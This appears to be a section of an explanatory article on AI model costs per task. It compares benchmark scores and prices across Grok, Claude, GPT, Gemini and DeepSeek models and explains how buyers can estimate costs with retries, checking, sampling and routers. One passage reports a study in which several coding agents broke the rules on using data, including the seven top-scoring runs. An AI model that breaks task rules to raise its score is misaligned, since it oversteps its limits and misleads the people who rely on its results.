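On CursorBench 4.0, several newer models scored higher than Grok 4.6 at a small fraction of its cost.

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Output tokens | Turns | Saving compared with Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, extra high | 41.4% | $6.10 | 49,814 | 56 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 42.3% | $0.32 | 77,057 | 59 | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 43.7% | $1.17 | 15,811 | 28 | 81% |
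| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, low | 44.9% | $0.60 | 290,651 | 161 | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low | 45.1% | $5.44 | 34,795 | 51 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high | 47.8% | $1.20 | 37,391 | 41 | 80% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, low | 50.6% | $4.09 | 94,200 | 110 | 33% |

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, six weeks after Grok 4.6. At low effort, Opus 5.5 was 81 percent cheaper than Grok, about the same discount that Baker had claimed for Grok over Fable 5. Of the 80 other entries on the leaderboard, 26 scored higher and cost less than Grok 4.6 at extra high effort.

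Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 were cheaper than Grok for different reasons. Opus 5.5 costs $4 for input and $20 for output, two to three times Grok's prices, but it took half as many turns and generated a third as many output tokens. A buyer comparing only list prices would have missed that saving. Haiku 5.5 took about as many turns as Grok and generated more output, but its list price is only $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output on prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

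The DeepSeek result is newer than the others. Cursor added four entries for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash between 22 October and 8 November. They scored from 44.9 to 47.7 percent and cost from $0.60 to $0.98. The model took about three times as many turns as Grok, so it may be a poor choice when someone is waiting for the result.

The comparison with Fable also changed. Grok 4.6 was still 65 percent cheaper than Fable 5.1 at max effort, which cost $17.28 per task, but Fable 5.1 scored ten points higher. At low effort, Fable 5.1 scored higher than Grok 4.6 and cost less.

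These results are more credible because Cursor belongs to SpaceX and has no obvious reason to make Grok look bad. They come from a single coding benchmark, but the Intelligence Index shows a similar pattern. Willison (2026), in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*, describes a November chart on which Meta's small Muse Ember scores about 36 at $0.14 per task. Grok 4.6 scores 31 and costs $4.68 per task, about 33 times as much.

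### Grok 4.7

SpaceXAI replaced Grok 4.6 after 40 days with Grok 4.7, released on 21 September. The new model has the same list price, also doubles its rates for long prompts, and has a fast variant at twice the price. Franzen (2026), in *Grok 4.7 pairs coding gains with the same affordable pricing*, warned that Grok 4.7's high token use could cancel the benefit of cheap tokens.

| Effort | Grok 4.6: score | Grok 4.6: cost | Grok 4.7: score | Grok 4.7: cost |
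|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33.4% | $2.25 | 33.1% | $1.58 |
| Medium | 36.1% | $3.48 | 41.6% | $3.49 |
| High | 40.4% | $5.20 | 43.9% | $4.69 |
| Extra high | 41.4% | $6.10 | 46.3% | $6.01 |

On CursorBench 4.0, Grok 4.7 at extra high effort used about 70,000 output tokens and 88 turns, compared with about 50,000 tokens and 56 turns for Grok 4.6 at the same setting. Its cost per task was still slightly lower. Input cost about six cents a turn, down from ten, possibly because of shorter contexts or better caching. At medium effort, Grok 4.7 matched Grok 4.6's extra high effort score for 43 percent less.

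Franzen's warning applies better to the Intelligence Index. Running the whole index cost $4,967 on Grok 4.7 at extra high effort and $5,324 on GPT-6 Astra at max, according to an October chart that Willison reproduces. Grok was only 7 percent cheaper, even though Astra's list prices were five times Grok's for input and eight times Grok's for output. Grok 4.7 is also expensive compared with Anthropic's newer models. On CursorBench, Sonnet 5.5 at high effort scored 1.5 points more than Grok 4.7 at extra high and cost 80 percent less.

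### Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released more models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20 percent less than the models they replaced. The table shows rates in dollars per million tokens. The last column shows the average price for the earlier mix with 90 percent cached input, again without cache-write charges.

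| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 6.00 | 0.73 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 | 1.80 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, to 30 November | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, from 1 December | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 1.50 | 0.075 | 7.50 | 0.34 |

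For an agent with this mix, GPT-6.2 Sol is 38 percent cheaper per token than Grok 4.6, even though its output price is two thirds higher. OpenAI now discounts Sol's cached input by 95 percent, while SpaceXAI discounts Grok 4.6's by 75 percent.

Sol's advantage per task is larger. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Sol a score of 57 at about 15 percent of GPT-6 Astra's cost. Astra costs $6.24 per task, so Sol would cost about $0.94, which is 80 percent less than Grok 4.6, and its score is 26 points higher than Grok's.

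We can estimate what the two most expensive models cost per task from their predecessors' token use. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and would cost at most about $5 per task if it used as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra. It may cost less, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results with fewer output tokens. Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* puts Fable 5.1's cost at $10.85 per task, so the same number of tokens would cost roughly $9 at Fable 5.2's prices. Both models probably cost more per task than Grok 4.6, but they can do work that Grok can't.

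Running the whole index on Gemini 4 Argon cost $2,407 in October, about half as much as on Grok 4.7. Google scheduled the prices of Argon and the larger Carbon to double on 1 December, which would raise Argon's total to about $4,800 and remove nearly all of that advantage. Argon's CursorBench cost of $4.57 at high effort would also double, to $9.14, if Cursor calculated it from the launch prices. A fourth Gemini 4 model, Neon, costs about 17 percent less per task than Carbon and scores slightly higher, according to Artificial Analysis.

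By mid-November, SpaceXAI no longer had a model on the index's Pareto frontier for cost per task. Most of the models on it were OpenAI's, and the rest were Anthropic's and Meta's. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found much the same on a benchmark of 206 difficult professional tasks, from chip design to law. Every model on that frontier was OpenAI's except DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at the cheap end. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored only 19.3 percent, so these tasks are far harder than those in the August index.

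### How long a lead in cost lasts

The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate it halves about every 3.2 months. If a rival's cost for the same score follows this trend, the time it needs to catch up is:

months = 12 × ln(rival's cost ÷ Grok's cost) ÷ ln(13)

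| Lead in August | Rival's cost ÷ Grok's cost | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|
| Baker's 85 percent over Fable 5 | 6.7 | 9 months |
| 69 percent over Fable 5 on the index | 3.3 | 5.5 months |
| 59 percent over Opus 5 on the index | 2.4 | 4 months |
| 19 percent over GPT-5.6 Sol on the index | 1.2 | 1 month |

Opus 5.5 passed Grok 4.6 on both score and cost on CursorBench after six weeks, much sooner than the formula's nine months. One reason is that Grok's lead on the harder tasks was small or absent from the start. Another is that the formula assumes a single rival improving at an average pace, while Grok had several competitors, any one of which could end its lead.

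The pace also varies a lot between tests. In Epoch's example, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year. Short exam questions may also be a poor guide to agent work.

Epoch's trend describes the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score, so a customer who always buys the newest top model may not save anything. Fable 5.1 cost 20 percent more per task than Fable 5 on the August index, even though Anthropic had cut the price of cached input by 75 percent. To benefit from the trend, a customer has to keep the same standard of work and switch when a cheaper model meets it.

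## Estimating the cost of your own work

Benchmark costs are averages over other people's tasks. A customer can estimate the cost of its own work by running each candidate model on a sample of real tasks, then dividing the total spent, including on failures, by the number of usable results.

### Choosing tasks and a standard

The sample should be a random selection of recent work, such as last quarter's support tickets. The main choice is whether to sample all the work as one pool or each kind separately. Separate samples cost more, but they make it possible to choose a different model for each kind of work.

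If a few projects supply most of the tasks in your sample, your cost estimate is less precise than the number of tasks implies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions made the margin of error on one reading test about three times as large.

Before seeing any results, the customer should decide what standard the work must meet, for example whether it must be good enough to use or better than the customer's own staff would do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used the stricter standard to estimate what AI would save on professional tasks from 44 occupations. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker. A customer who needs only acceptable work would therefore overestimate its cost by using the stricter standard.

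If two graders often disagree about the same result, the standard is too vague to distinguish models whose scores are a few points apart. In GDPval, experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time.

The standard should also cover how the model did the work, because the run with the best score may have broken the rules. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Ten of the 312 runs in their main experiment broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores.

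### Running the models

Each model should be tested in the harness the customer will use. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on the same job in six harnesses, three times each. At list prices, the average cost was $0.08 in a harness called pi and $1.86 in Claude Code. The provider charged the cached rate for about 98 percent of pi's input but only 2 to 11 percent of Claude Code's. With pi's cache hit rate, Claude Code's tokens would have cost $0.20. Claude Code cached 96 to 97 percent of its input on the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so its cost with one model couldn't have been estimated from a test with the other.

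The customer should also try several effort levels and set them explicitly, because defaults differ. On one office-work benchmark, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5 used about eight times as many output tokens at max effort as at low. A higher level is a waste of money if it doesn't raise the success rate.

A run that ends after three turns because it crashes or the model refuses the task costs almost nothing, so it lowers the average bill and can make the model look cheap. Comparing the average cost of failed and accepted runs helps to spot this. Failures can also be expensive. *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing* found tasks on which a small model cost more than a large one because it went on for a long time and still failed. Cost per success should include the cost of both kinds of failure, as it does in *CarryOn* (2026), a study of how agents manage their context.

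### Logging and pricing the tokens

The log should record fresh input, cached input and output tokens for every request, because you can't tell from a run's total which requests crossed a price threshold. It should also include reasoning tokens, which some harnesses report separately from other output. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, reasoning made up about a third of the tokens the models generated. If the calculated cost is well below the invoice, missing reasoning tokens are one likely cause.

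A low cache hit rate on a long run often means that something near the start of the prompt changes between turns. To prevent this, OpenAI's harness adds new material only at the end and always lists tools in the same order. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching reduced costs by 41 to 80 percent on long agent tasks across three providers.

Grok 4.6's rates double when a request reaches 200,000 tokens. A customer whose requests often get that long can limit how much text each tool returns. OpenAI's harness limits it to 10,000 tokens by default. Summarizing older parts of the conversation also shortens the prompt, but the prompt then no longer matches the text the provider has cached, so the next request costs more per token.

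The customer can then price the tokens with the formula for one attempt, using the discounts and surcharges that apply to its account. Keeping the token counts makes it easy to recalculate the cost when a provider changes its prices.

### Adding retries and checking

Suppose each attempt costs c for the model and r for checking, and succeeds with probability p. A customer who retries until an attempt succeeds always makes the first attempt, makes a second with probability 1 − p, a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. If the attempts are independent, the expected number is:

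1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1 / p

Each attempt costs c + r, so:

cost per accepted result = (c + r) / p

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) derived this formula without the checking cost, which Patwardhan and colleagues included. The formula also works for a customer who tries each task once and abandons the failures, even if retries would not have been independent. A hundred attempts then cost 100 × (c + r) and produce 100 × p accepted results.

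The table applies the formula to Artificial Analysis's August figure of $0.84 per task for Grok 4.6 and its July figure of $2.03 for Opus 5. The success rates are hypothetical. The last column shows the success rate at which Opus would cost the same per accepted result as Grok does at a 60 percent success rate.

| Checking cost per attempt | Grok at 60% | Opus at 65% | Opus at 70% | Break-even rate for Opus |
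|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.40 | $3.12 | $2.90 | none |
| $1 | $3.07 | $4.66 | $4.33 | 99% |
| $10 | $18.07 | $18.51 | $17.19 | 67% |
| $86 | $144.73 | $135.43 | $125.76 | 61% |

If checking costs $10 (ten minutes at $60 an hour), Grok is slightly cheaper than Opus when Opus succeeds 65 percent of the time and slightly more expensive when Opus succeeds 70 percent of the time. If checking is automatic and free, Grok is cheaper even if Opus never fails, because one Opus attempt costs more than Grok's $1.40 per accepted result. But automatic checks that miss important errors aren't free, because whoever relies on the bad result bears the cost.

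The $86 in the last row is the average cost of an expert's review in GDPval, based on 109 minutes of work. At that price, Opus needs to succeed only about one percentage point more often than Grok to make up for the difference between the two models' bills.

### When retries aren't independent

A model that fails a task once is more likely than average to fail it again, because some tasks are harder than others. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems. The best agent solved 63.5 percent of the problems on a single try and 76.2 percent within five tries. If retries had been independent, the second figure would have been about 99 percent.

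A customer who stopped at the first success or after five failures would have needed between 2.7 and 3 attempts per solved problem. The formula gives 1.6, so it would have underestimated the cost by at least 40 percent.

Some failures also come from the way people retry. If the failed attempt stays in the model's context, the model may repeat the mistake. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) shows mathematically that clearing the context before retrying reduces the number of attempts needed.

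Switching to another model may help less than expected, because models tend to fail on the same tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, they first failed on the same request 45 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by chance. On 19 of the chains, every model failed all eight of its attempts.

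At some point it is cheaper for a person to do the task. If that costs H, then trying a model once and having a person do the task after a failure costs:

c + r + (1 − p) × H

If checking each attempt costs $10 and each failure takes an hour of someone's time at $60, a task costs $34.84 with Grok at a 60 percent success rate and $33.03 with Opus at 65 percent. Because failures are this expensive, Opus now breaks even with Grok at 62 percent. Retrying with Grok is worthwhile only if it has more than an 18 percent chance of success, which is the $10.84 cost of making and checking another attempt divided by $60.

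Patwardhan and colleagues used the same formula in GDPval, where a professional's own work cost $361 per task on average and GPT-5's tokens cost 474 times less. But after paying for reviews and for professionals to redo the 61 percent of tasks on which the model didn't win, using GPT-5 was only 1.18 times cheaper than having professionals do all the work. Halving the model's price would have saved about 38 cents out of roughly $307 per task. They note that a person would adjust the instructions after a failure, which should make a retry more likely to succeed. Their estimate also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

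### How many tasks to test

In the example with $10 of checking, the choice depends on whether Opus's success rate is above or below 67 percent. To detect a difference between 60 and 67 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference of that size, each model needs about 740 tasks:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.07² ≈ 740

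That assumes each model gets its own set of tasks. If both do the same tasks, some of the variation in difficulty cancels out. By Miller's method, a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results would cut the number to about 370. The software library *evalci* (2026) can do this calculation and allow for shared difficulty.

A customer with too few tasks can run each one several times. In Miller's illustration, running 198 questions ten times each reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Running 1,980 different questions once each would reduce it to about 4.2 points, so new tasks are better than repeats when available. Repeats help most when a model's answers vary a lot from run to run. On a set of math problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation typically contributed at least twice as much noise as the choice of questions.

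Testing both models on 740 tasks would cost about $16,900 in the example, nearly all of it for checking. If both models had a true success rate of 60 percent, choosing Grok would save $1.98 per accepted result, so the customer would need over 8,500 accepted results to recover the cost of the test. The test would cost less if the customer could use the accepted results. If Opus's true rate is close to 67 percent, the two models cost almost the same, so choosing the wrong one does little harm.

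A pilot of a few dozen tasks is still worth running because it can reveal a failed cache or a model that costs several times as much as another, though it can't reliably rank models whose scores are a few points apart. It should include some repeats, because costs also vary from run to run. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's tests, one harness cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09 on three identical runs.

### Paying more for reliability

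PitchBook argued in July that a more reliable model can be cheaper despite a higher token price. Its model charges $17 for each failed attempt, or about ten minutes of an employee's time:

cost per completed task = (c + $17 × (1 − p)) / p

With this formula, Claude Opus 4.8 costs $2.56 per completed task, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 costs $5.83 despite its lower token prices. But PitchBook assumed their success rates, 90 and 75 percent respectively, rather than measuring them. It also assumed that every model uses 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens per attempt, with no caching, and that retries are independent. PitchBook acknowledges that real failures are correlated and says that assuming independence makes cheap models look better than they are. It presents the analysis as investment research and says it shouldn't replace the reader's own judgment.

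Charging only for failures assumes the customer learns for free which attempts failed. If someone had to spend $17 checking each attempt, the two costs would be $19.56 and $22.83. The difference would still be $3.28, but Muse Spark would be 17 percent more expensive instead of more than twice as expensive. For any two models, adding a $17 check to every attempt leaves the dollar difference from PitchBook's formula unchanged but makes the percentage difference much smaller.

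Measured success rates strengthen the case for reliability. In the Ruby on Rails tests, Grok 4.6 passed 52 of 63 runs for $49, and Opus 5 passed 58 for $120. Grok is cheaper per passed run only if each failure costs less than about $9. At PitchBook's $17 per failure, a passed run costs $4.54 with Grok and $3.53 with Opus.

Grok isn't the cheapest choice in those tests, however much a failure costs. GLM 5.3 Flash passed as many runs as Grok for $3.31, and it is the cheapest model if a failure costs less than about $10. Above that, Claude Fable 5.1 is the cheapest, with 58 passes for $75. The $10 threshold is rough, given the margin of error in the pass rates.

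### Sending routine tasks to cheap models

Cheap models are good value when checking their work costs little. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of agent tasks, counted a task as solved only if the model succeeded in all three trials. Each solved task cost $0.58 with GLM 5 Turbo, which solved 57.1 percent of tasks, and $2.69 with GPT 5.4, which solved 60.2 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70.8 percent at $2.67 per solved task. But if checking each trial adds $10, a solved task costs about $53 with GLM and $45 with Opus.

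A customer can use different models for different parts of a job. In *Fable & The End of the Free Lunch* (2026), the programmer Breunig describes designing software with Claude Fable 5 and then giving the routine coding to GLM 5.2, at roughly a ninth of the price. *RSI-Router* (2026) notes that small models can often handle some stages of an agent's task even when they couldn't complete the whole task alone.

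Software called a router can make this choice automatically. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *AgentRouter*, trained a small classifier to pick one of four levels of model for each step of a task. It cut costs by 72 percent compared with using a top model for every step, and kept 97.3 percent of the quality. Two older routers, designed for single questions, saved 31 and 44 percent.

Even that small loss of quality costs money. If the top model completes 90 percent of tasks, the router would complete about 87.6 percent. At $17 per failure, the extra failures would cost about 41 cents per task. The router therefore saves money only if a run with the top model costs more than about 57 cents. Switching models during a task can also raise the bill, because the new model can't use the old one's cache and has to read the whole context at the uncached rate.

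It is simpler to try the cheaper model first and use the more expensive one only if it fails. In the example with free checking, suppose Grok succeeds on 60 percent of tasks and Opus on 65 percent, with a correlation of 0.5 between their successes. Opus would then solve about 36 percent of the tasks that Grok failed. Together they would complete 74 percent of tasks at $2.22 per accepted result, compared with $3.12 for Opus alone. If checking each attempt costs $10, using both costs $21.06 per accepted result, more than using either model alone.

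*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, 2026) reports that published routers have reduced costs by 50% to 80%. Elbakoury warns that a good average can hide poor results on one kind of task. A router that handles routine emails well but sends difficult complaints to a weak model could still meet its overall target, so the customer should measure success separately for each kind of task. The router also needs retesting as the models and the mix of tasks change.
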